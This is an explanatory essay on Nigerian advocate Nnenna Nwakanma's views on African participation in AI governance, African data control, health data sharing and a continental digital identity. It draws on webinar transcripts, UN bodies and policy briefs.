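# Nnenna Nwakanma on African voices and inclusion in AI governance

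## Nnenna Nwakanma's career and her public record on AI

Nnenna Nwakanma is a Nigerian digital rights advocate. She has worked on free software, affordable internet access and internet policy in Africa, and in recent years she has also spoken about artificial intelligence (AI). She argues that Africans should help make the rules for digital technology and benefit from it on their own terms. The rules for AI are called AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, institutions and negotiations that determine how people build and use AI systems.

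Nwakanma approaches the subject as a campaigner and policy adviser, not as an AI researcher. She has said little about AI, mostly speaking at conferences and on panels. Her views on the internet go back much further, and they help explain her remarks on AI.

### From free software to digital rights

Her early cause was free and open-source software, whose licences let anyone run, study, change and pass on the code. She co-founded the Free Software and Open Source Foundation for Africa and sat on the board of the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of "open source" and decides which licences meet it. Price aside, such a licence is useful to a country that buys most of its software abroad, because local programmers may repair or translate a program without asking its maker. In her remarks on AI, she returns to the question of who may adapt a technology,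 and to whose problems.

She also helped found two networks of African campaigners on information policy and worked with the United Nations for fifteen years. Her best-known post was at the World Wide Web Foundation, which Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the Web, set up to defend it as a public good. She coordinated the foundation's work in Africa, served as interim policy director around 2019 and later became Chief Web Advocate. She spent much of her time on the foundation's Alliance for Affordable Internet, which pressed governments and companies to lower the price of a connection, and on its Web We Want campaign for people's rights online.

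She now runs a consultancy. In a 2025 webinar, transcribed and summarised in Digital Watch's *African priorities for the Global Digital Compact*, she said she gives technical assistance to countries and organisations that are working out their approach to digital policy, and that her projects include the UN's Global Digital Compact. She described herself in five words: advocacy, strategy, policy, diplomacy and Diplo. Diplo is DiploFoundation, a non-profit where she studied, which trains diplomats and others in internet policy. She also said she had campaigned for "digital dignity", by which she means that digital systems should treat Africans as people with rights and should not require of them what is not required of others.

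Her consulting work on AI is in health. In 2024 she advised HealthAI, a Geneva-based organisation that works on the regulation of AI in medicine, and in the webinar a year later she said she was working on health data across Africa.

### The forums and the two compacts

Nwakanma has spent much of her career in and around the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting on internet policy, and was among the speakers at the opening of its 2013 meeting. The forum grew out of the World Summit on the Information Society, which the UN held in two parts, in 2003 and 2005. Governments, companies, campaigners and engineers debate policy there, but the forum cannot make binding decisions, and what they agree on may or may not become law elsewhere.

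The forum follows the multistakeholder model, in which governments, business, civil society and technical experts all take part. The usual alternative is negotiation among states alone, where someone like Nwakanma has no seat unless a government gives her one. The difference matters a lot to an independent advocate but less to people who are not online, who are still the majority in Africa. Opening a session on Africa's part in the summit process at the forum's June 2025 meeting, Mactar Seck said African connectivity had risen from 2.6% in 2005 to 38%, according to Digital Watch's *Lightning Talk #29 Multistakeholder Engagement in Africa's WSIS+20 Review* (2025).

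A compact, unlike a forum, is a political agreement among states. It sets out common aims but does not bind its signatories as a treaty would. UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact by consensus in September 2024, as Digital Watch's *Open Forum #48 Implementation of the Global Digital Compact* (2025) records. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #5 Bridging digital divide for Inclusive Growth Under the GDC* (2025) lists its five objectives in short form as connectivity, inclusion, data governance, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence. Under the AI objective, governments agreed to set up an international scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on AI governance.

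The African Digital Compact is the African Union's own framework for digital policy across the continent. It has ten pillars, which Digital Watch's *African priorities for the Global Digital Compact* (2025), the advance notice for the webinar, groups under four themes:

- affordable connectivity for all Africans
- the governance, partnerships, infrastructure and skills needed to bring it about
- uses of the technology, where AI appears beside innovation, the digital economy and public services
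- safeguards such as cybersecurity, data protection and privacy

So AI is one item among many in the African text, while in the UN text it has an objective to itself.

African officials were writing their compact while the Global Digital Compact was still open to change, so they could use theirs as a bargaining position as well as a plan for home use. Moses Bayingana presented a draft of the African compact at a regional consultation that the UN Economic Commission for Africa (UNECA) held on the "zero draft" of the global one, the first version that governments negotiated over. According to the webinar notice, the African Union developed its compact after the UN had floated the global one. Moctar Yedaly, a former African Union official who spoke at the webinar, placed the African decision later, right after the world had adopted the global compact, which cannot be quite right given Bayingana's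 draft.

### What she has said about AI, and where

Nwakanma's earliest known statement on AI is a keynote address about AI in Africa, which she gave at the Africa AI Conference in Kigali, Rwanda, in June 2023. The later ones are the DiploFoundation webinar and a joint appeal from a meeting at the Vatican, both in September 2025. There are probably others, since advocates speak on many panels that no one transcribes.

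The webinar, held on 10 September 2025 from 13:00 to 14:30 UTC, is the fullest source. Digital Watch's notice and eTrade for all's listing, *African Priorities for the Global Digital Compact* (2025), give the same date and time. A remark by Amr Aljowaly, an African Union Commission official taking part in a personal capacity, also fits that date. He spoke of a UN policy dialogue that would open with the eightieth session of the General Assembly "in a few weeks".

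The event was about the African Digital Compact. Katherine Getao, a retired Kenyan public servant, moderated, and the other main speakers were Yedaly, who now directs the Africa hub of a global forum on cybersecurity expertise, and Margaret Nyambura Ndung'u, a former Kenyan cabinet secretary. Going by the time stamps, Nwakanma spoke for about 24 minutes, very little of it about AI. When Getao asked her what flavour AI might take in Africa, she talked about the personal data that European governments require of African visa applicants. Near the end, Getao passed on two audience questions, one about AI safety and one about an African AI. Nwakanma said a couple of sentences about AI and moved on to how Africa should measure success. Her position on AI at this event therefore has to be inferred largely from what she said about data, identity and dignity.

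The transcript needs to be read carefully, because it seems to be lightly edited output from speech-recognition software. Nwakanma appears as Nina, Nana and Nenna, and her consultancy as "Leaning", which is probably a mishearing of her first name. The Malabo Convention, the African Union's treaty on cybersecurity and data protection, appears as "Malibu". In the transcript of his closing words, Yedaly wonders how Africans are going to protect "our daughters", but he clearly meant "our data".

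Readers can easily correct slips of that sort. Wrong speaker labels are worse because the sentences under them read normally. A long passage in which Yedaly warns about foreign control of African data appears under Aljowaly's name. The context shows that Yedaly was speaking. Getao had just asked him the question, and Nwakanma, who spoke next, said she had wanted to come in while he was talking. Some of Yedaly's later remarks, on whether African academia and civil society are really independent of government, appear under Getao's name.

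The summary that Digital Watch prints above the transcript adds errors of its own. It credits both Nwakanma and Yedaly with warning of "digital colonisation", but Nwakanma never used Yedaly's phrase. She mentioned colonising once, when she said that the Africa she wants will not "go and colonise other people". The summary also describes her argument as one about "data sovereignty", meaning the power of a people or state to decide how others hold and use data about them. That is fair for part of her case, but it was Ndung'u who used the term in the discussion, while Nwakanma spoke of dignity. The summary reports no explicit disagreement between the speakers, although Yedaly flatly rejected Ndung'u's earlier comparison of data with oil. It also gives Nwakanma's word count as 1,535, roughly half the number in the transcript under her name.

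Her own speeches seem unlikely to include another speaker's words, because they are long, in the first person, and full of details that fit nobody else on the panel, such as a Nigerian passport that the embassy in France reissued within five hours and journeys by road from Côte d'Ivoire to Cameroon. The transcript is good evidence for the substance of what she said and weaker evidence for her exact wording. The summary is not reliable evidence for either.

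### The "AI global ambassador" and the Holy See

In the same webinar, Nwakanma called herself "an AI global ambassador". She said she was speaking from Italy because she had been invited to the Holy See, and that the Pope was interested in AI and had "reached out to a few of us".

It is not known who made Nwakanma an ambassador. She named no appointing body, and there is no sign that a government or the UN gave her the title. It adds no authority to what she says. People who worked with her in Rome that week described her differently. LeggeZero's *Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)* (2025), published in an Italian newsletter on AI and law, called her a Nigerian activist for digital rights and open internet access. Translated (2025), a translation company whose chief executive belonged to the same group, called her simply an activist.

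Nwakanma did not name the meeting she was invited to, but the dates and place fit so well that it was almost certainly the third World Meeting on Human Fraternity, which the Vatican hosted on 12 and 13 September 2025. The Holy See Press Office's *Audience with participants in the “World Meeting on Human Fraternity”* (2025) lists the organisers as Saint Peter's Basilica, the Fratelli Tutti Foundation and two other bodies, and reports that Pope Leo XIV received the participants on the morning of the 12th. Religion News Service's *Pope Leo urges ‘covenant of humanity’* (2025) counted fifteen roundtables that day, on subjects from agriculture to sport, with one on AI. LeggeZero, whose writer belonged to the AI working group, places Nwakanma at the group's drafting table in the Vatican on 11 September, the day after the webinar.

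The Fratelli Tutti Foundation had launched the initiative after Leo's election in May 2025. Riccardo Luna, the Italian journalist who coordinated it, described a process of about a hundred days, with members from different regions and disciplines. They met online for several weeks, then gathered in Rome to write a common text line by line. Participants included prominent AI figures such as Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, and Geoffrey Hinton followed online. A repost of the resulting text, *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* (2025), lists eighteen drafters, including Nwakanma. The only other drafter from Africa is Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist who directs a laboratory on AI accountability at Trinity College Dublin.

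*Fraternity in the age of AI* sets out eleven principles. One is that nobody should develop superintelligence, AI that would surpass human intelligence, until there is both clear public consent and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably. Another rules out legal personhood for AI systems. The text also calls for a binding international treaty and an independent oversight body with enforcement powers.

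Nwakanma's name among the appeal's drafters is good evidence that she could accept the text, but not that every clause states her own view or that she argued for any particular part. LeggeZero's writer recalls that the group debated the meaning of "superintelligence", sometimes heatedly, but does not record who took which side. The press coverage does not show her position either. Religion News Service focused its coverage of the AI table on Bengio, Tegmark and the musician will.i.am, and the newsletter of the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark heads, picked out much the same people.

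Two passages in the appeal are close to her usual concerns. One says that the benefits of AI "should not be monopolized". The other asks scientists, companies and policymakers to listen to data workers, who label and sort the material on which AI systems train, and to the communities that bear AI's material burdens. But the appeal does not mention Africa or the price of an internet connection, a subject she had campaigned on for years.

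## Who takes part in writing the rules

In 2026 the UN announced on the website of its *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that every country now had "a seat at the table of AI". The Dialogue is a yearly conference that governments promised in the Global Digital Compact. A seat can mean being present, being heard, or being able to change the outcome, and a country can have one of these without the next.

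Attendance is the easiest form of participation to count. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states came to the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. Sixteen hours of speaking time, shared equally, would have given each person about fourteen seconds.

Developing countries were heard in the negotiations over the UN's new scientific panel on AI, in the sense that others took in their argument and answered it, but they seem to have lost the dispute. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, describes it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to have some say in running the panel and more say in nominating its experts. The richer countries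 of the Global North would not accept any channel for government influence, and the resulting panel is formally independent of governments.

Who has power over the outcome is easiest to see in a vote. When the General Assembly was appointing the panel's members in February 2026, the United States objected and asked for a recorded vote. It lost 117 to 2, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Each state has one vote in the Assembly, so any African government's vote counted as much as that of the United States. But the governments were only approving forty names that the Secretary-General had recommended.

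### Her speeches on the internet, 2013 to 2015

Nwakanma made her case for participation in four speeches about the internet. Speaking for civil society at the opening of the 2013 Internet Governance Forum in Bali, she reminded the forum of principles it had already agreed to, including multistakeholder participation "at all levels". She said it was not clear how well anyone had kept that promise, and that it might be time to start measuring (Web Foundation, 2013). She also asked for more remote participation and for better internet governance at the national level, because that is where "home" is.

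The next speech deals most fully with how people make rules. Nwakanma gave it at NETmundial, a conference on the future of internet governance held in São Paulo in April 2014, where she was billed as "representing Civil Society, Worldwide". She told the delegates that the multistakeholder approach was becoming muddled and losing its meaning. The Web Foundation's *Nnenna Nwakanma delivers keynote speech at opening ceremony of NETmundial* (2014) quotes her asking for "meaningful participation from developing countries and under-represented groups". She thought it was not enough to train a few people superficially. She then asked who would pay, and suggested putting part of the fees for domain names back into governance.

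A year later, she spoke at the Global Conference on Cyberspace in The Hague as the Web Foundation's coordinator for Africa. She thanked the Dutch hosts for making room for more of civil society, but said that "we" did not yet include "all of us". She meant mainly the people whom high prices kept offline, then almost 60% of the world. She argued that the conference's future success depended on inclusiveness. According to the Web Foundation's *All of the people, all of the Internet, all of the time* (2015), she also asked delegates to support an African campaign for a declaration on internet rights and freedoms. This was the only one of the four speeches in which she asked an international audience to back a text that Africans were promoting.

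By the November 2015 Internet Governance Forum in João Pessoa, Brazil, Nwakanma's subject had shifted, and she talked mostly about cost and rights. Speaking for the Web Foundation and for herself, she compared the internet to a lollipop with human beings at its centre. The Web Foundation's *We must put people at the heart of the Web* (2015) contains almost nothing on who should write the rules.

In these speeches, Nwakanma mostly asked for people to be present and for others to listen to them. She never claimed to speak for Africa or asked for a set number of African seats. She said much less about who should decide when participants disagree. That matters little in a forum that cannot make binding decisions, but it leaves a gap in her argument once governments vote.

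### The argument applied to AI

How far Nwakanma would apply all this to AI is partly guesswork. In the 2025 webinar she called for African states to act together on data, but she did not ask for African seats on any AI body. Aljowaly did, saying that Africans, whether from the continent or abroad, deserved places on the UN's panel of scientists, and that the UN's policy dialogue should give space to the African Group of diplomats in New York. Yedaly complained that Africans adopt global agendas but "don't sit around the table to formulate" them, according to the Digital Watch transcript.

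Her argument would apply to AI roughly as follows. The wording is not hers, and extending her argument from the internet to AI is an inference.

1. AI rules and products made elsewhere affect Africans.
2. People who are absent when others make the rules are poorly represented in them.
3. African participation would change the result.
4. Therefore Africans should take part in making the rules for AI.

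The G7, the OECD and similar bodies have written AI frameworks for small groups of states, as Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out, while people in the Global South (Africa, Latin America and much of Asia) are among those most exposed to AI's harms. But some of the harm originates within African countries. Tombe and Kilungu (2026), in *Priorities for Africa*, a policy brief for the Stimson Center in Washington, describe how networks of accounts promoted pro-government hashtags with AI-generated pictures during Kenya's protests against a tax bill in June 2024. Some of the pictures showed protesters waving Russian flags to suggest foreign meddling. Although the software may well have been foreign, the decision to use it this way was domestic, and a Kenyan seat at the UN would have done little about it.

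The second premise is true more often than not, although states do speak for one another. In the General Assembly debate of February 2026, Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the bloc of developing countries to which African states belong, and called for their "fair inclusion" in AI governance. But a bloc can put forward only what all its members accept. At the Geneva Dialogue five months later, Uruguay's own statement referred to human rights law, but EJIL: Talk! found that the bloc's statement did not mention human rights, freedom or dignity, which is Nwakanma's own standard.

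Tombe and Kilungu count 25 African states, about half the continent, in the convention under which governments discuss autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without a human decision. Combatants have used armed drones, most of them only partly autonomous, in Libya, Ethiopia, Mali and Sudan. The European Union attended the talks in 2024, but the African Union did not. As a result, no one there was responsible for representing the continent as a whole, though no one has shown that the African Union's presence would have changed the talks.

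### Africans on the UN's AI bodies

The third premise is the hardest to establish, and the UN's own bodies are the obvious place to test it. The earliest was a High-level Advisory Body on AI. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the scientific panel the "direct product" of one of the advisory body's recommendations.

The CyberPeace Institute writes in its biography of Nwakanma that she was "recently nominated expert" for this advisory body. She is not among the 39 people listed in the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, and there is no sign that she ever sat on it. Someone probably put her name forward and the UN chose others, in which case the biography is accurate but easy to misread. Four members held posts in Africa: Mohamed Farahat in Egypt, Seydina Moussa Ndiaye in Senegal, Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem in South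 Africa and Philip Thigo, an adviser to the Kenyan government. Abeba Birhane, who later worked with Nwakanma on the Vatican appeal, was also a member but held her posts outside the continent.

The African share is larger on the scientific panel, whose three-year term runs from February 2026. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists eight African nationals among the forty members, which is about Africa's share of the world's population. The co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines, are not African. At least four of the eight hold university posts outside Africa, at Princeton, ETH Zürich, Luxembourg and Dalhousie in Canada. Two work at African universities, Vukosi Marivate in Pretoria and Joyce Nakatumba Nabende at Makerere in Uganda. Another of the eight, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Ethiopia, runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya and appears to be one of the four panel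 members whom Oweke counts as employees of big American technology firms.

Living abroad does not make someone a poor judge of what Africa needs, and Aljowaly had expressly wanted Africans abroad to count. iAfrikan's *The quiet rise of African intelligence* goes further and presents the appointments as Africa "reshaping the conversation itself". That is premature, because the article describes what the eight have worked on, such as Marivate's language software, but identifies nothing they have changed. Members also serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of the continent. Their job is to synthesise existing research in annual reports, and the first, a preliminary one, came out on 1 July 2026. They do not write rules, though they may be able to influence which evidence governments see.

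Governments discuss rules at the Dialogue, which cannot bind them either. Ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first session. Getting there was an obstacle. Muriithi, in *The Future of AI Is Being Written. Is Africa Holding the Pen?*, recalls a remark by Linda Bonyo, head of the Kenyan organisation Lawyers Hub, that more than half of the world's conversations on AI governance take place in Geneva, yet Africans face some of the highest visa refusal rates when they try to attend. "More than half" sounds like a rough estimate. Nwakanma had made the same complaint about visas in the webinar, where she said that after handing over all the data an embassy demands, "you are not even sure that you will get the visa". The next session is in New York in May 2027, so most African participants will need an American visa instead of a Swiss one.

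Some evidence suggests that developing countries have shaped the agenda. According to Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026), the resolution that set up the Dialogue directs it to address "capacity gaps" and to help developing countries build skills in high-performance computing. Access to the technology was also the only recurring theme in the Geneva statements on which EJIL: Talk! thought governments might commit to something. Countries with few computers and few specialists would be expected to have these priorities. But the United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, told the General Assembly that the panel and the Dialogue were a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Its opposition makes any influence developing countries have over the Dialogue less valuable.

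Nobody knows whether African participants in particular have changed anything, partly because nobody keeps track. The African Observatory on Responsible AI, in a submission to the Dialogue based on consultations with African experts, asked the UN to report publicly "whose input shaped final decisions". Thirteen years ago in Bali, Nwakanma proposed measuring how well multistakeholder participation was working, which would have served much the same purpose.

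However, her conclusion does not depend entirely on the third premise. If dignity is the standard, making rules for people without asking them is wrong in itself, even if they would have chosen the same rules. This defence is again an inference from what she has said about dignity. It justifies asking Africans but does not show that asking them will do any good.

### Objections

A seat in global AI governance may achieve little for a country that cannot act on what it wins there. Tombe and Kilungu think global governance is necessary but insufficient, and their survey supports this view. They list 13 African countries with a finished AI strategy, 14 with one in progress and 23 for which they have no data. None has the independent oversight body that the African Union's AI strategy calls for, and the existing task forces and councils belong to governments. Davies (2026), in *Nigerian cyber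 security expert highlights Africa’s AI shortfall*, reports a similar view from Ojo Emmanuel Ademola, a professor of cybersecurity, that the continent has plenty of vision but lacks "implementation muscle". In the webinar, Yedaly likewise said that for decades leaders have adopted African Union plans without an implementation plan or the money to carry them out.

Nwakanma would probably accept most of this. She called the national level "home" in 2013, and a year later she wanted participation at global, regional and national levels. Some global gaps would be easy to close, such as the African Union's absence from the weapons talks. But a government with a handful of AI specialists presumably has to send to Geneva the same people who would otherwise be drafting its laws. For such a government, the objection is a good reason to put the work at home first and leave more of the international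 meetings to the African Union.

It is also doubtful how far a delegate speaks for anyone outside the government. The same Kenyan state that would send a delegation to a UN meeting ordered an internet shutdown during the 2024 protests, according to Tombe and Kilungu, and Kenya's human rights commission has recorded 82 detentions since. The same doubt applies to the AI for Good Global Commission, a separate body on which Africans gained eight seats in July 2026. A head of state, Rwanda's president Paul Kagame, holds a prominent African seat as co-chair, according to Whitehead (2026) in *Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission*.

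The multistakeholder model is meant to address this objection, but it only partly does so at the Dialogue, where non-governmental groups can take part "to a more limited extent" than states, according to Global Partners Digital. Nwakanma also faces a difficulty because the developing-country bloc wanted governments to have more say over the scientific panel, whereas she complained in 2014 of "one stakeholder hijacking the process". Giving African governments more power is a different goal from giving African citizens more power, and in the talks on the panel the first might have come at the expense of the second.

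The last objection, which applies to Nwakanma herself, is that a few well-known advocates, fluent in English and used to conferences, may come to stand in for a continent. The CyberPeace Institute calls her a "voice bearer" for women, rural populations, the unconnected and civil society across the world. No one person could speak for all these people, and they did not choose her and cannot replace her. In her defence, her absence would hardly have helped them, and she has used her platform to ask for wider participation. To achieve this, the African Observatory on Responsible AI suggests funding travel for people who cannot afford it, holding working sessions in African cities, and making a deliberate effort to include French- and Portuguese-speaking countries, speakers of smaller languages and the workers who label data for AI systems.

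Moving the meetings to Africa would not by itself make them inclusive. When Rwanda hosted an AI summit in Kigali, entry was by invitation and the guests were mainly companies and regulators, according to the University of Sheffield's *Pioneering new approaches to AI through participation*. Campaigners, researchers and ordinary users may have been shut out even without being refused a visa.

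## Who controls African data

In the 2025 webinar, Getao asked Nwakanma what policies Africa needs to make the best use of AI. Nwakanma talked about data for more than four minutes without mentioning AI. According to the Digital Watch transcript, she was responding partly to Yedaly's warning and partly to a participant called Tim, who had posted a link to an EU website in the chat.

Data and AI are nonetheless closely connected. Developers train most current AI systems on very large numbers of examples, and a system tends to do worse on people and places that its examples leave out. Whoever holds the examples therefore has a say in who can build such a system, and for whom. Systems also need data once they are in use. A program that scores loan applicants, for example, needs each applicant's details.

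Lacina Koné, head of Smart Africa, an organisation of 41 African states, makes the first of these links explicitly. In *Data is the new oil*, an April 2025 interview in African Business, he says progress in AI depends on the quantity of digital data. The African Union's *African Digital Compact* (2024) likewise calls for national and regional "data pools" to support AI models that meet African needs. Nwakanma praised the compact but did not mention that passage, and her answer is linked to AI only by Getao's question.

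### The visa example

Nwakanma said Tim's link led to a page for travellers who do not need a visa. She then listed what Africans who do need one must hand over. For her last British visa, she gave her fingerprints, her passport and the usual biographical details. She said the British and EU authorities also want a work contract and six months of bank statements, certified by the bank. The British asked for the papers to land she had bought, so she scanned them all. They also have her children's details. Some students must add a medical test, and she said the United States had recently begun to demand access to applicants' social media.

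She added that European governments share all this among themselves, so whatever she gives one EU country is open to the rest. She then asked which EU citizen would give an African government as much information for a visa.

Her account is a traveller's testimony, and she produced no documents to support it. Another speaker, probably Getao, backed up part of it, saying that European embassies had wanted her title deed and six months of bank statements even when she was an invited speaker. The claim about sharing is weaker. The Schengen countries do share a visa database, but Britain is outside both the EU and the Schengen area, and a database of applicants and their fingerprints need not include land papers.

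The visa example illustrates unequal bargaining power well. An applicant can protect her data only by giving up the trip. Her government can do little to help, since a single African country that made the same demands of Europeans would probably lose visitors long before it changed any European rule. But Nwakanma did not compare European visa forms with African ones, so she assumed the answer to her closing question. States also have a fair interest in knowing that visitors can support themselves and will leave, and the speaker who supported her accepted that European governments need some reassurance about crime and illegal migration. The better complaint is that embassies ask far more of Africans than of others and, as Getao added, do not make clear whether they destroy the files afterwards. This is a complaint about digital dignity, and it would hold even if embassies never leaked the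 data.

Nwakanma also recalled that Zimbabweans who wanted to visit Côte d'Ivoire once had to apply at a French embassy, because France had a mandate to issue Ivorian visas. Under this arrangement, which she thought an electronic visa had since replaced, the Ivorian government itself let France collect data on Africans travelling within Africa.

In her visa example, Nwakanma did not claim that any government trains AI systems on visa files or uses AI to sort applicants. A government that holds such detailed files could do either, but the example is not evidence that any does.

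### Health data and the broom

Nwakanma's second example came from her own work on health data. She said some African countries insist that their data stay within their borders and then "easily give it" to a non-governmental organisation based in France or Britain, which may even present the arrangement as development. The same countries, she said, will not give other African countries access. "We are cheating ourselves," she concluded. She did not name a country or an organisation.

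The point about African countries not sharing data is well supported. Speak Up Africa, a health advocacy group, argues that differing national rules make cross-border research harder. It points out that the continent bears more than 25% of the world's disease burden but hosts less than 4% of clinical trials, though a lack of money and laboratories must account for much of that gap. *Strengthening Population and Public Health Data Governance*, a journal article, adds that sharing becomes crucial as African health systems adopt AI. A small country may have too few cases of a disease to train an AI system to recognise it.

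The part of Nwakanma's account about European organisations is harder to check. In a white paper on health partnerships with the Global North, APHRC (2026) describes African health systems as "externally influenced" and wants the two sides to govern such partnerships together. This fits her account but does not document the transfers she described.

Data protection law, rather than hypocrisy, may also explain the pattern. African laws often allow a transfer abroad if the person consents or if the receiving country protects data adequately. France should meet the second condition easily because EU law is strict, while a neighbouring country with a weak law or no working regulator might not. If this is the reason, criticising governments will not help much, and either the neighbour needs a better law or the two countries need a common one.

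Her remedy was for African states to act together, and she introduced it with a proverb about the traditional West African broom, a bundle of thin palm-leaf ribs. Anyone can snap one rib, but the bundle is hard to break. She said the proverb was in the African Digital Compact, and the African Union text does have a version of it, "Sticks in a bundle are unbreakable", at the head of a chapter on aligning African policy with the UN's compact. Nwakanma applied it to data, where a foreign government or company would lose little by ignoring one African state or offering it a separate deal, but would lose a lot by ignoring all of them at once.

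Some of this work has begun. In February 2025 campaigners pressed the African Union summit for a regional framework on health data, according to allAfrica's *Africa Leading the Way*. NewsTrendsKE's *Africa Sets Course to Strengthen and Harmonise Health Data Governance* (2025) reports that a few months later the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention announced it would start harmonising health data rules. Neither step yet gives a doctor in one country access to a record in another.

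### Digital colonisation

Yedaly was much more pessimistic about who controls African data. In the late 1990s, he said, most African countries privatised their telephone companies. Foreign operators started with licences for voice calls, moved into internet service, and added each new generation of mobile network until they owned everything. Governments took the licence fees and are still bound by the agreements. He said people who think they are customers of free social media are really "the menu". He called this digital colonisation and feared that Africans were already losing the battle.

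Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, the Senegalese member of the UN's advisory body, had applied the same idea to AI in February 2024. In IPS's *AI Expert Warns of 'Digital Colonization' in Africa*, he said large AI companies might impose their products across the continent and leave no room for local ones. He said that multinationals own most of the data Africa generates and that their infrastructure is abroad, where most African AI experts also work. He also feared that companies would use Africans as guinea pigs for new technology.

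Salami (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, digital colonialism, and the implications for Africa's future development*, explicitly compares control over African data to the power that colonisers held over African labour and territory. The comparison is apt where outsiders set the terms and take the profits, but weaker in other respects. Copying data does not use them up as mining uses up ore, people sign up for these services because they want them, and in Yedaly's own story African governments granted the licences.

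In Nwakanma's health example, unlike in either warning, much of the fault lies with African governments. This makes her argument less sweeping and, in one way, more hopeful, because two neighbouring health ministries could agree to share records without first having to overcome opposition from a multinational.

### Where the data should be kept

Debates about African data often confuse four ideas, which a hospital record in Lagos can illustrate. Nigeria has data sovereignty over the record if Nigerian law determines in practice who may use it. Data localisation is a legal requirement to keep data inside a country's borders, so the record would have to be on a server in Nigeria, but a foreign company could own that server. Personal privacy is the patient's ability to keep others, including the Nigerian government, from reading the record. Digital dignity concerns how others treat the patient.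 A foreign clinic would violate it by demanding full records only from Nigerians, even if it kept those records secure.

Koné argues that "African data must stay in Africa". He wants African countries to have their own data centres and to harmonise their policies, and he calls data "the new oil". Yedaly also wants Africans to localise their data, but he rejects that phrase because he thinks people may trade oil but should not trade data. Nwakanma sounds closer to Yedaly on this point ("my personal data is my personal data"). Unlike both men, however, she did not call for localisation, and nothing she said would rule out storing African data abroad on fair terms. She wanted African countries to have the access to one another's data that she believes EU members have, and she criticised governments that keep data at home and then give it away.

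Koné's rule would also be hard to follow now. By his own count, Africa has 152 of the world's 8,000 data centres, less than 2%. Wamkele Mene, head of the African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA), estimated in April 2026 that the continent would need more than 700 by 2035, according to Biometric Update's *AU Protocol on Digital Trade expected to boost DPI in Africa*.

Data localisation can happen without anyone ordering it. In 2026 Kenya's data protection regulator drafted guidance that would make organisations assess whether another country's protection is adequate before sending it personal data processed by AI. CIPESA, an African digital rights organisation, objected that this could "trigger blanket data localisation" (Kambua, *CIPESA Weighs in on Kenya’s Draft Guidance Notes on AI*). Presumably a company unsure whether another country's protection is adequate would keep all its data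 in Kenya. It might then lose access to cloud computing and AI models that run on servers abroad. This is a forecast based on a draft, but a plausible one. A rule meant to protect privacy could cut Kenya off from its neighbours as well as from Silicon Valley.

African states have already negotiated a compromise. Under the African Union's *AfCFTA Protocol on Digital Trade*, a member state may not require businesses from other member states to use local servers as a condition of trading there, and it must let data cross borders for digital trade. Both rules have exceptions for security and legitimate public policy. The *Annexes to the African Continental Free Trade Area Protocol on Digital Trade* (2025) direct states to encourage African-owned companies to use servers in any member state. This comes close to what Nwakanma wants, with freer movement of data inside Africa and a preference for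 African facilities.

But the protocol would do little for her health example, because it does not cover information held by a state or on its behalf. The records of public hospitals therefore appear to fall outside it. As of April 2026, the protocol had also not yet taken full effect, which requires 22 ratifications. The Malabo Convention is a discouraging precedent. Kimumwe, also writing for CIPESA, notes that it took almost nine years to enter into force and that only 16 countries have ratified it, although 40 have their own data protection laws.

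An African country could keep all its data at home and still have to rent computers or AI models from an American or Chinese company. In a July 2026 joint statement, published by CIPESA, two coalitions of Global South campaigners said that a handful of companies from those two countries control over 90% of the world's data-centre capacity for AI.

### A digital identity for the whole continent

Nwakanma's most concrete proposal is a digital identity that works everywhere in Africa. She already carries a digital version of her Nigerian identity card on her phone. She would like every African to have one, with a number linked to the holder's driving licence, school and hospital records. In her example, a West African travelling by road from Ghana to Nigeria has a health problem and goes to a public hospital, where the doctor uses the card to look up the patient's data and work out the best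 treatment. She also wants Africans to be able to use public services in one another's countries, and hopes that citizenship will eventually "go beyond nationality".

The medical benefit could be large, at least where hospitals keep digital records and have reliable electricity. Travel might also become easier if African governments trusted one another's identity systems. A border officer could confirm a traveller's identity without opening a new file, and Nwakanma suggested that one country could then issue visas on behalf of others.

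She did not say whether she meant one continental database or national systems that recognise each other. The second is more realistic, and less dangerous because no single office would hold all the data. African states have also chosen this route, as the African Union protocol requires them to have digital identity systems that work together.

The main danger is in linking the records. Nwakanma objected to laying her work, money, property and family before a visa officer. A number that opens someone's licence, school and health records could give an African official a similar view, and the holder might not know. Leaks are another risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) describes how a Nigerian government health agency left thousands of applicants' personal data in unsecured online storage. A leak of iris data would be harder to remedy, because people can't change their irises as they would a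 password. Kambua recounts that in 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled against Worldcoin, a private project that scans people's irises to prove they are human, for processing the iris data of hundreds of thousands of Kenyans without the required impact assessment.

Such a system would also leave some people out. Ndung'u raised this in the webinar when discussing Kenya's online government portal, which she said offers over 22,000 services. She said that officials assume everyone can use it, but that rural people, disabled people and those who cannot afford to stay online often cannot. A hospital that required a digital identity could turn away a patient whom it would have treated under the old paper system.

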